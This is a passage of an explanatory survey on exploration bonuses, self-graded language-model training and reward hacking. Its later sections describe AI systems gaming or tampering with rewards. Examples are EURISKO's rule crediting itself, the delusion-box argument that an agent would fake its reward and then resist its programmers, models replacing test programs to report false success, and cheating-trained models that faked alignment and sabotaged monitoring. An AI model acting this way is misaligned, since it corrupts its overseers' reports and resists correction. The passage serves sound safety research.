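| Same, with the average subtracted | 1.67; 36.4 | 1.67; 51.8 | 1.26; 51.2 |

The last version did best where the ordinary bonus distorted the task most. With the largest bonus, it learned almost five times as fast and its routes were about a sixth shorter. In the first column, learning was faster with the ordinary bonus. Forbes and colleagues suggest that in an easy task the agent may learn to anticipate the subtraction too early. The bonus in the third row provably preserves the best policy, but in the two harder settings it helped no more than having no bonus.

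In a second test, an agent had to walk along a cliff edge to a goal. The researchers chose random network distillation partly because it would be a bad bonus in such a small world. The agent with the ordinary bonus never reached the goal, while the agent with the averaged correction did as well as one with no bonus.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) generalises the idea by letting the program subtract each bonus at any later time, such as a fixed number of steps afterwards, as long as it subtracts the whole bonus exactly once. The paper proves that this method covers every potential-based bonus that preserves the best policies.

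### Correcting a bonus only when it misleads

These methods had worked in small worlds with short runs. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried them in *Montezuma's Revenge* with random network distillation as the bonus. The agent whose bonuses were all subtracted at the end never scored a point. The subtraction has to offset discounting, so in a long run it becomes a penalty large enough to wreck the training. With a discount factor of 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 takes a subtraction of about 2.7 after 100 steps and about 23,000 after 1,000 steps.

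Subtracting each bonus sooner helped, and a delay of one step worked best, but the agent still scored lower than an agent with the ordinary bonus. A delay of zero would remove the bonus.

The researchers also tested policy-invariant explicit shaping, a method by Behboudian and colleagues that gradually reduces the weight of the bonus to zero. They set the weight to reach zero halfway through training, leaving only the task reward for the second half. The agent did well at first, but its score dropped rapidly as the bonus neared zero and never recovered, so it evidently still needed the bonus to keep finding rewards in this game.

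Their own method, called ADOPS, leaves a bonus alone unless it would change the agent's mind about an action. One network estimates how much task reward to expect and another how much bonus. The program then compares each action with the average for the current policy:

- If an action is worse than average for the task, but the bonus makes it look at least as good as average overall, the program lowers the bonus until the action looks slightly worse.
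- If an action is at least as good as average for the task, but a small bonus makes it look worse overall, the program raises the bonus until it looks average.

Suppose the current policy's expected return is 2 in task reward and 1 in bonuses, for a total of 3. One action would bring 1.5 in task reward, an immediate bonus of 0.9 and later bonuses worth 0.8. Its total of 3.2 would make it look better than the current policy, even though it earns less task reward. The program cuts the immediate bonus to just under 0.7, which brings the total to just under 3. If the immediate bonus had been 0.5, the total would have been 2.8 and the program would have left the bonus unchanged.

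This method does not rely on balancing out the bonuses at the end of a run, and it lets the total bonus depend on what the agent does. This does not contradict the 1999 theorem because the method uses information about the specific task, whereas a potential has to be safe for any task. However, the guarantee depends on accurate estimates. The proof also assumes that training never settles on a policy that the agent could improve by changing one action in one state.

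Early in training the estimates are poor, so Forbes and colleagues made a second version that phases in the correction. Over 20 runs each, both versions scored higher on average than the ordinary bonus, but the difference was statistically significant only for the phased version (p = 0.038). A variant with half the usual bonus learned faster still. This suggests the standard weight was too high, and it isn't clear how much the correction would add to a bonus with a better weight.

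Chen, Hong, Pajarinen and Agrawal proposed a different solution in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022). Their method adjusts the weight during training, lowering it when exploration is unnecessary and raising it when exploration is needed. Forbes and colleagues object that it requires extra networks and computation and doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Given how the methods with that guarantee performed in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the guarantee may matter less than whether the agent learns.

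### A capped bonus for language models

Language models that practise mathematics, with a program checking each final answer, also explore too little and tend to settle early on a narrow range of approaches. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025), a project led by researchers at Tencent, tested a bonus for unusual answers.

They first tried visit counts, using a numerical summary of each answer to sort it into a cell. Most answers fell into the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts could not tell a new line of reasoning from a familiar one. They then turned to the model's own probabilities. For an answer of T tokens, the bonus is

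B = −(1/T) × (log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(token T))

where each probability takes the question and the earlier tokens into account. The less probable the model finds its own answer, the larger B is. The reward for the answer is

total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB)

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and ω is a weight that falls during training. The researchers set α to 1 and κ to 3, so the bonus can never exceed a third of the task reward. With ω at 1, four answers might score as follows:

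| Answer | B | Reward without the cap | Reward with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and familiar | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Correct and unusual | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| Wrong and familiar | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Wrong and very strange | 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.67 |

Without the cap, the strange wrong answer would score higher than the familiar correct one, and the model could raise its reward by writing nonsense. The cap ensures that every correct answer scores at least 1 and no wrong answer scores above −0.67. Training then favours unusual correct answers over familiar ones, and it penalises wrong answers most heavily when the model was confident about them.

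So if the model can learn to answer a question correctly, the highest-scoring answer is always correct. But the bonus doesn't cancel out as a potential-based bonus does, and a model that is sometimes wrong can increase its reward by giving up accuracy. If it is right 60% of the time with answers it finds highly probable, its average reward is about 0.2. If it is right 50% of the time but always earns the full bonus, its average reward is 0.33.

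The training algorithm, GRPO, can also weaken the cap. It generates eight answers to each question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. With only two answers, one correct with a reward of 1 and one wrong with a reward of −1, the results are +1 and −1. If both are wrong, with rewards of −0.7 and −0.9, the results are the same. As the equations stand, when every answer is wrong, the algorithm reinforces the strangest one as strongly as it would a correct answer. This effect might help a model that is stuck, but the cap does not limit it.

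Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion parameters, and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. The bonus raised the average score from 48.2 to 50.6. Scores rose by 2.5 points on each of two sets from the AIME, a difficult American competition. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so this is less than one more problem solved on average. With 16 attempts at each problem, the share of 2024 AIME problems that the model solved at least once rose from 41.9% to 48.5%. The paper's text lists this gain as about 8 points, but the figures in its table differ by 6.6.

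The improvement depended on removing the bonus in time. With a constant weight, the average was 48.2, the same as without a bonus. Reducing the weight steadily gave 48.7, and keeping it high before dropping it abruptly gave the 50.6. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent's score collapsed as the bonus faded. The language model probably avoided this because it was already solving many problems, so the task reward alone could keep the training going.

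The bonus also kept the model more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, which makes its confidence a more useful guide to whether an answer is right. During ordinary training, that difference in confidence gradually disappeared.

A second version of the method measures uncertainty about rewards instead of unusual wording. Several small networks share the language model's main network and learn to predict the reward, each from a different sample of the model's answers. The bonus is how much their predictions differ, again with a cap. Using two networks barely raised the average (from 46.5 to 46.6), while four raised it to 48.5 and sixteen to 48.6. The differences between predictions shrank during training, much as a visit-count bonus does.

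Neither bonus helps with an answer that the model never writes. The cap also relies on the checker to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. If the checker accepts a false answer, the model receives up to a third more reward for expressing the same mistake in an unusual way.

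## When the learner judges its own ideas

Many questions have no checker that can separate right answers from wrong ones, so researchers have tried rewarding a model's answers based on its own judgement of them. Douglas Lenat ran into the main difficulty with this approach in the early 1980s.

### A rule that took the credit

Lenat's program EURISKO looked for new ideas in fields from set theory to chip design. It gave each idea a score between 0 and 1,000, called its Worth, and changed the score as the idea proved useful or useless. The rules of thumb that guided the search had scores too, and the program could write new rules and delete old ones.

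Some scores had a solid basis. In Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships, the program simulated many battles and found that enough armour made a ship immune to energy guns, so the Worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100. Its fleets won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982. The program also recorded where its ideas came from. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, it at first listed Lenat as the creator of every idea in the game, but increasingly listed a rule instead.

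Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a rule that edited such records. H59, one of the first rules the program wrote, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited, but at first he couldn't see what the rule was doing so well. He then found that whenever the program made a conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This was hard to prevent because the rules could change any of the program's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He finally moved a small part of the code to a protected level that the rest of the program could not change. Another faulty rule was that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be deleted. That rule was also machine-made, and luckily it was one of the first the program deleted.

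Protected code stops a learner from editing its reward record. It doesn't help when the learner's own opinion sets the score, because a change of opinion is then enough to raise it. A language model in training normally can't write to its reward record, but if its answers determine the reward, every update to the model also changes the grader.

### Three ways for a model to grade itself

One method is to let the model vote. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning, had a model answer each question 64 times and treated the most common answer as correct:

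reward = 1 if an answer matches the most common answer, otherwise 0

The model practises on the test questions but never sees the official answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the same rule with 32 answers to each question.

A model can also earn reward for being confident. Intuitor, a method that Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a measure called self-certainty. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give its formula:

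reward = average over the answer's tokens of KL(uniform ‖ model's probabilities for the next token)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the model's probabilities are from being equal across all tokens. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. If each has a probability of 0.25, the reward is 0. If one has 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the reward is about 0.43, and if one has 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, it is about 2.08. The reward is the same whichever token has the highest probability.

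*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoVo, a method that bases the reward on the model's confidence during its reasoning. After each step, a program checks which candidate answer the model now rates most probable. Consistency is the share of steps at which this is the model's final answer. Volatility measures how late in the reasoning a different answer last rated highest. In the simpler version, the reward is consistency minus volatility, averaged over all attempts that reached the same answer. If four out of five steps in an attempt favour the final answer, consistency is 0.8. The reward before averaging is then 0.6 if the exception comes early, with a volatility of 0.2, but only 0.2 if it comes later, with a volatility of 0.6.

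Zhang and colleagues prefer to combine the two numbers as vectors, to reduce the influence of outliers. As written, their formula gives volatility no effect if it is the same for every attempt in a group. They also add a curiosity bonus for improbable steps.

In self-play, a model sets its own questions as well. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, gave a model a topic, such as algebra word problems, and trained it in two roles. The solver earns its reward by majority vote. The proposer, which writes the questions, earns

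reward = 1 if some but not all of the solver's answers agree, otherwise 0

The experiments use four answers per question, so the most common answer has to appear two or three times. Four matching answers suggest the question was too easy, and four different ones suggest it was too hard. For programming, the proposer also writes five tests, and the solver's reward is the share that its program passes.

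### When five wrong answers outvote three right ones

Suppose a model answers the playroom question eight times. Five answers wrongly name the bell as what starts the music, and three correctly name the blue block. The vote gives 1 to each wrong answer and 0 to each right one, so all eight rewards are wrong.

The policy-gradient update from the blue-block example shows what happens next. The model starts with a probability of 5/8 for the bell and 3/8 for the blue block, and the average reward is 5/8. With a step size of 1, the bell's score rises by 5/8 × (1 − 5/8), or about 0.23, and the blue block's score falls by the same amount. If the bell keeps winning the vote, the error spreads:

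| Updates | Share of answers naming the bell | Chance that the blue block wins five or more of eight new votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 14% |
| 1 | 73% | 4% |
| 2 | 80% | 1% |
| 3 | 85% | 0.3% |

The right answer could win by luck at first, but each update makes this less likely. He et al. prove that the majority answer's share approaches 100% if the same answer keeps winning and every update raises its share. They call this sharpening, because training strengthens a preference the model already had.

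If the five matching answers had been right, the same arithmetic would have raised the model's accuracy from 63% to 85%. The vote can also help when the model usually gets a question wrong, as long as its wrong answers mostly differ from one another. Suppose two of the eight answers give the same wrong answer, one is right, and the other five are wrong in five different ways. The vote picks the repeated wrong answer, but it correctly gives the other five wrong answers a reward of 0, so five of the eight rewards are accurate.

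### Early gains

Zuo and colleagues reported large improvements. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after training on each test's questions without their answers. AIME 2024 and MATH-500 are mathematics tests, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
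| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one test also improved its scores on the others, so it hadn't just settled on answers to particular questions. The method helped some weaker models less. Mistral-Nemo's score on AIME 2024, for example, fell from 0.8% to 0.

The confidence reward also worked at first. Zhao and colleagues reported that Intuitor did as well on mathematics tests as training with correct answers, and that it carried over better to programming.

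CoVo raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 from 63.6% to 68.2%. The best of four methods that used correct answers reached 67.6%, and majority voting reached 67.8%, two questions out of 500 behind CoVo. Zhang and colleagues present CoVo as matching or beating supervised training, but supervised training gained only four points.

Self-play raised a similar model's accuracy on three-digit multiplication from 79.1% to 94.8%, and on linear equations from 44.0% to 60.0%. When Chen and colleagues instead rewarded the model only for putting its answer in the right format, whether or not it was correct, accuracy reached 82.6% and 55.3%. Most of the improvement in algebra may therefore have come from learning the format, though most of the improvement in multiplication did not. Training the proposer made little difference to multiplication, where accuracy reached 93.4% with an untrained proposer.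 The figures are somewhat inflated because Chen and colleagues reported the best test score that each run reached within 100 steps.

### What happens with longer training

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for longer. On two of three problem sets, majority voting did about as well as training with correct answers. On the third, DAPO, a set of about 17,000 harder mathematics problems, accuracy on other tests rose for 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with correct answers kept improving the model. The self-assigned reward jumped just as accuracy fell. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

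Under the voting rule, a model that always gives the same answer always earns the full reward, because it always agrees with itself. Giving one answer is also easier than learning mathematics. Zhang and colleagues had warned that a model could satisfy the vote by answering "0" to everything. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows an example. After 846 steps of training on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also found the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both answers earned the full reward. Training had taught the model not to report the right result even when it could still work it out.

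He and colleagues tested whether better settings could prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five self-rewards, tuning each separately, and found that nearly all settings eventually failed. Even the most stable version of majority voting collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The rewards failed in different ways:

- A reward equal to the probability of the whole answer made answers too short. If every token has a probability of 0.9, ten tokens together have a probability of 0.35, but a hundred have only 0.00003.
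- Rewards for low uncertainty per token led to repetition, since a phrase is easy to predict once the model has started repeating it.
- Majority voting and self-certainty declined most slowly.

They also trained the same model on one problem at a time, using a confidence reward. In 22 of 25 cases, the model became more certain of the answer it had started with, whether right or wrong. In the other three, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong.

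Researchers disagree about why the early gains disappear. *No Free Lunch*, a 2025 study of confidence rewards, argues that models improve at first because they learn the expected format, then get worse because they stop using the linking words that express uncertainty and help them change direction. In reply, He and colleagues argue that uncertainty can't be the whole explanation. In their tests, untuned models started with more uncertainty than versions that had learned from worked examples, yet collapsed sooner. They think the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy matters more.

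He and colleagues saw no collapse in 600 steps when they trained on 32 or 128 problems, while sets of 512 or more led to reward hacking. With 32 problems, the model's overall behaviour also changed much less. This may explain why training on a short test can work when training on a large collection fails. But training on a short test isn't always safe. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small Qwen model trained on competition problems lost the ability to solve some that its initial majority vote had got right.

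In another experiment, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 training steps the majority answer was never correct, yet the model's scores on two other mathematics tests still improved. They suggest that sharpening helps on other problems where the model's confidence is well placed. Alternatively, the gain may have had little to do with which answers were rewarded.

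### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Shao, Li and colleagues, tested that possibility directly. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, including one that ignored the answer and was in effect a coin toss. These were the approximate gains on MATH-500:

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29 |
| Majority vote | 27 |
| Only answers matching a wrong label | 24 |
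| Coin toss | 21 |

The coin toss carried no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability that the training brought out. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing computer code, even when it can't run the code, and its answers are more accurate when they include code. The share of answers containing code rose from about 65% to over 90%, even with the random reward.

The effects of random rewards should cancel out on average, but a detail of the training algorithm, GRPO, prevented this. GRPO limits how far one round of training can push a token's probability, typically to 20% above or below its old value. A token with a probability of 0.02 can therefore rise only to 0.024. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, but no probability can exceed 1, so that limit never applies. This favored habits that were already common, and the benefit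 of random rewards disappeared when the researchers removed the limit.

The same rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models. This affects how to interpret other results, because many of the most impressive gains from self-rewards come from Qwen models. In these experiments, majority voting beat a random reward by only about six points, so a rise from 46.7% to 83.4% on the same test with the same model isn't enough by itself to show that the vote taught the model which answers were right. Researchers would need to compare the vote with a random reward and repeat the test on unrelated models. Zuo and colleagues also found gains in Llama and Mistral models, which are better evidence for the vote, though they were mostly smaller.

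Psychologists have had a similar argument about pigeons. In 1948, B. F. Skinner gave hungry pigeons food at regular intervals, whatever they were doing. Six of the eight birds developed a distinctive routine, such as turning anticlockwise or thrusting the head into a corner of the cage. Skinner thought food had happened to arrive during some movement and strengthened it. The bird would then make the movement more often, so the next delivery was more likely to coincide with it too. He compared the birds' behavior to superstition.

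In 1971, John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment and recorded the birds' behaviour in more detail. Most of their pigeons ended up pecking as the next delivery approached, although they had often been doing something else when the earlier food arrived. Pigeons naturally peck when they expect food. The deliveries seemed to bring out behaviour the birds already had, rather than strengthen random movements.

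Their account is closer than Skinner's to what happened with Qwen. The random reward strengthened a habit the model already had, which happened to be useful. The mechanisms differ, since the pigeons were anticipating food and the model's habit grew through a quirk of the algorithm. But in both cases, an improvement or a new routine after a reward doesn't show that the learner has discovered what the reward was for.

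### Losing variety

Training on agreement removes variety even when the majority is right. Eight identical answers all earn the same reward, so none is better than average and the model learns nothing more from that question. It may also lose other correct ways to solve the problem.

If the majority is wrong, the loss makes recovery harder. At the start of the playroom example, a batch of eight answers had a 98% chance of containing the blue block. If the blue block's share falls to 1%, that chance drops to about 8%. Even if the designers then bring in a perfect checker, it will seldom have a correct answer to reward.

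CoVo's curiosity bonus is one attempt to keep answers varied. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, instead divide the answers into subgroups and find a consensus within each, giving more weight to confident reasoning. They report a relative improvement of 13.1% on AIME 2025. The method keeps more than one candidate answer, but the consensus in any subgroup can still be wrong.

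Self-generated questions can also become too similar. Chen and colleagues found that 6,400 questions written before training were less varied than questions written one at a time by a proposer that was still learning, even though the model had been asked for varied questions. The model also learned less from the questions written before training.

### Checks from outside the model

A stricter vote avoids some errors. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only when the consensus is strong, and using negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. If the designers required 75% agreement, the five votes for the bell would earn nothing, but seven would still earn the reward. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes another safeguard, which monitors whether correct answers are disappearing from the vote and intervenes before a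 wrong majority takes hold. The survey concludes, however, that the reward in all these methods still depends on the model's own answers.

Lenat thought that automated discovery needed a field where the program could run or simulate experiments. Executable checks meet this condition for some modern tasks. A program either passes a test or fails it, and a proof checker applies the same rules however confident the model is. Such checks are, according to He and colleagues, the most promising way to continue training without human labels. But in Chen and colleagues' programming task, the model also wrote the tests, so a test with the wrong expected output would reward a faulty program.

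Checking can also be easier than solving, even when the same model does both. In the puzzle Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 3 × 5 + 7 to make 22. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained models to solve these puzzles and had them judge their own solutions. The accuracy of the judgements fell at around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own leniency, but then recovered while real performance kept rising. However, it stabilised only a little above 50%, and the smaller untuned model succeeded with just one of two ways of asking for a judgement. A calculator would have judged these solutions more accurately, so the result matters more for tasks that a calculator can't check, which the experiment didn't include.

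Data from outside the model can also limit the damage. Rewards for predicting real documents are based on words the model didn't write, so it can't raise its score merely by agreeing with itself. Chen and colleagues suggest mixing some labelled questions into self-play for the same reason.

Shafayat et al. recommend stopping training early, when accuracy peaks on a small set of questions with known answers. The self-assigned reward can't show when to stop, because it keeps rising through the collapse. He et al. use collapse to test how much a model will gain from later training with correct answers. Across seven models, those that lasted longer under majority voting before collapsing gained more. They define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards are accurate, so the test requires correct answers, although they say it doesn't.

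For ideas that no program can check, the known answers have to come from people. For example, Singh and colleagues' grader for associations was a language model that they had adjusted using human ratings. Ratings of a model's early work may not apply to what it writes after thousands of updates, so people need to keep judging new samples. Small samples can reveal a serious failure. If people find that 40 of the 50 answers the model rates highest are correct, but only 25 of 50 in a later sample, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, however consistent the model's own judgments are.

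## From gaming the reward to wider misbehaviour

A model that answers "0" to every science question has found an easy way to earn its reward, but the damage stops at the science questions. AI safety researchers also worry that a flawed reward could make a system misbehave in ways that have nothing to do with the task. It helps to keep three risks apart:

- A system games the score when it earns a high reward without doing what the designers wanted, although the grader works exactly as they built it. A program that passes every test without solving the problem does this.
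- It tampers with the reward when it changes the grader, the grader's inputs or the reward record, as EURISKO's rule did by adding its name to the lists of discoverers.
- It values discovery for its own sake if it keeps looking for new things when no reward depends on them, even if people would prefer it to do something else.

There may be no sharp line between gaming a reward and tampering with it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the exploits of large models as an escalating hierarchy rather than isolated bugs. Valuing discovery is a separate matter, because a system could value discovery without ever cheating.

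### The delusion box

Tampering is easiest to analyse in an imaginary agent that controls its own senses. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a paper from 2011, place a "delusion box" between an agent and the rest of its world. At every step the agent acts on the world and also gives the box a program, d, which turns the world's real output into what the agent observes:

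observation = d(real output)

At first d changes nothing. The agent can replace it with any program, including one that always shows the same picture. The box stands for any shortcut a capable agent might find in reality, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

A reinforcement learner receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of what it observes. It can therefore program the box to show a reward of 1 for ever. The agent may not be certain that the box exists, so let P be the probability it assigns to the box and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth more than P, because the box pays 1 at every step if it is real. Leaving it alone is worth less than P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, since the agent can't earn more than 1 even if there is no box. Comparing the two, Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent will use the box at the latest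 when

P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If honest work earns an average reward of 0.5, the agent abandons it by the time it is 67% sure of the box. If honest work earns 0.9, the threshold is 91%. A higher average reward for honest work makes the agent wait for stronger evidence, but it doesn't remove the incentive to abandon that work. *Delusion Box* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with an earlier, similar argument about AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner.

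Giving an agent a different aim doesn't necessarily prevent this. An agent designed to reach a goal will fake reaching it if it judges success only by what it observes. An agent rewarded for predicting its next observation will blind itself by having the box show something easy to predict. But Schmidhuber's reward for learning progress would soon run out on such predictable observations.

Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement learner to a drug user, except that the agent can still reason and receive information about the world. Their delusion box corrupts the reward itself, whereas the drug in Redish's model of addiction corrupts the prediction error.

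So far the agent risks nothing by using the box, but in a second version the world can also rewrite the agent's code. A reinforcement learner with a working box already gets the maximum reward, so it only needs to prevent changes to its code. For a simplified case, Ring and Orseau argue that the best such agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive. An agent that started by faking its reward would then have a reason to resist its programmers.

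### An agent that only wants to know

The one agent in the paper that doesn't settle for the box is a knowledge-seeking agent. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, describes it as an agent that needs no teacher and aims only to explore its world completely. It starts with every world that a computer program could describe, gives each a prior probability, and crosses out those that its observations contradict. Its utility, which it tries to make as high as possible at some distant time, is

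utility = −(total prior probability of the worlds not yet crossed out)

Suppose there are eight equally likely worlds, each with a delusion box. If each observation of the real world rules out half of the remaining worlds, their total probability falls from 1 to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, so the agent's utility rises from −1 to −0.125. If the agent instead has the box show a blank screen, all eight worlds predict a blank screen, so it can't rule any out and its utility stays at −1.

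Ring and Orseau conclude that the best knowledge-seeking agent will not use the box consistently, and suggest that this kind of agent may be the best choice for a general AI. Their conclusion depends on several idealisations, and they support it with "arguments" rather than full proofs. This argument covers an agent that already knows the true world when it plans. They expect an agent that is still learning about the world to behave similarly.

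The agent also needs unlimited computing power, both to keep track of so many worlds and to work out in advance what any program will make the box display. An agent with limited computing power can't predict every display, so it could have the box generate a pseudorandom sequence and then "discover" the seed, as in Rayhawk's thought experiment about manufactured secrets.

Noise is another difficulty. Each possible world in this model is a program with no randomness, so a world with a television showing static must specify every speck. Each speck the agent sees then rules out all the worlds that specified something else. Ruling out worlds counts as knowledge under this definition, so the agent would be strongly drawn to static.

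The most important idealisation is that the agent calculates its own utility. A real program with a curiosity bonus receives the bonus as a number, which its learning algorithm treats like any other reward. If the program learns to pursue that number and can reach where the computer stores it, it is in the same position as the reinforcement learner with the box, even though its reward is called intrinsic.

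Designers could also keep an agent out of the delusion box without making it curious. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes defining utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. Such an agent compares plans by their effects on the modelled world, so it gains nothing by faking its observations. It needs an accurate model, but the paper argues that an agent with a bad one would have simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

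An agent that avoids the box can still be unsafe. The knowledge-seeking agent values people only as something to learn about. It also has to prevent changes to its code, because after a change it might no longer choose its experiments well.

### Whether cheating spreads

Researchers who train language models have studied whether a model rewarded in training for cheating on one kind of task behaves worse elsewhere.

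Betley and colleagues had shown in 2025 that something like this happens with imitation. They trained models to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws, and the models then gave harmful or deceptive answers in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that rewards can cause it too. Their experiment had three stages:

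1. They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its prompt or by training it on synthetic documents that described the cheats.
2. They trained it by reinforcement learning on some of Anthropic's real training tasks, which they had chosen because the cheats worked there.
3. They tested it in situations that had nothing to do with those tasks.

The models that learned to cheat also pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged safety research. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov describe the effect as strong and consistent across all of Anthropic's tests. They list three remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, giving the model varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case.

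The usual explanation for why permission to cheat helps is that a model has learned from human writing to associate cheating with bad character. Training that makes cheating more probable therefore also makes other traits of that character more probable. If the prompt allows the cheating, it is no longer a sign of bad character, so rewarding it leads to less misbehaviour elsewhere.

Other researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly, because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with four open models and a set of competition programming problems that allowed three cheats. They then gave the models versions of Anthropic's six tests. The table shows how often some of the models that had learned to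 cheat misbehaved:

| Model | How it learned of the cheats | Average of six tests | Chance to harm a colleague for its own gain | Chance to undermine monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |
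| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |

The first Olmo 7B run had the highest average, but most of it came from one test, the colleague scenario. Without that test, the run would average about 2.4%. The Olmo 7B comparison model, which had the same training with the cheats disabled, also drifted slightly towards bad behaviour, so cheating can't explain the whole increase.

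Some of the harm may come from the documents. In two of the four models, training on the documents raised the misbehaviour score before any reinforcement learning began, which did not happen in Anthropic's experiment.

Yudelson and Ivanov left the documents out and trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, on a varied set of programming tasks, letting the models find the cheats themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before cheating. It also replaced a system program that the tests relied on with one that always reported success, which is tampering rather than gaming. After training, both models cheated more on unfamiliar tasks than they had before.

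But neither became worse in other ways. They scored about zero on Anthropic's six tests, apart from one that Kimi had sometimes failed before training as well. Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to provoke wider misbehaviour by telling the model during training that cheating was evil, so that it would have to defy its instructions to earn the reward. The model soon went back to cheating, but its scores on the other tests still didn't change.

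Both models do become broadly misaligned when researchers train them to imitate bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov think their own training taught the models a set of tricks instead of a general disposition. They suggest that documents about cheating might lead a model to treat all the tricks as one trait and link that trait with a malicious character. They admit that longer or better-tuned training might have produced a different result.

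In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested the link with character more directly. They used Llama 3.3 70B and 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so the model could pass only by cheating. Their misbehaviour score averages ten measures, and higher is worse. Models that learned to cheat after reading hints in the prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36 over five runs. With an inoculation prompt, cheating models scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

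Jose and Stastny then tried to inoculate a model in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a helpful way to find weak spots in tests. The model seemed convinced, as it spoke well of cheating, defended it in debates and approved of its own cheating answers. After it learned to cheat, however, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 over four runs, which was higher, and therefore worse, than all five runs without the documents. If the documents had made no difference, this group would have had the four highest of the nine scores only once in 126 times.

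Documents of this kind can still change what a model learns from its reward. When Jose and Stastny used documents to link cheating with certain ethical opinions, models that learned to cheat adopted those opinions. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. Two models given the same reward for the same behaviour could therefore learn different things from it, depending on the associations they started with.

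Inoculation prompting also has a mixed record. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in their models. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide misalignment until something in the context triggers it, so a model that passes the usual tests might still misbehave in other settings.

All these experiments rewarded models for passing tests, not for having new ideas. A grader for ideas also has loopholes, as the strange wrong answers in mathematics training showed, but none of these studies tested whether exploiting them changes a model's wider behaviour.

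### Grading the reasoning itself

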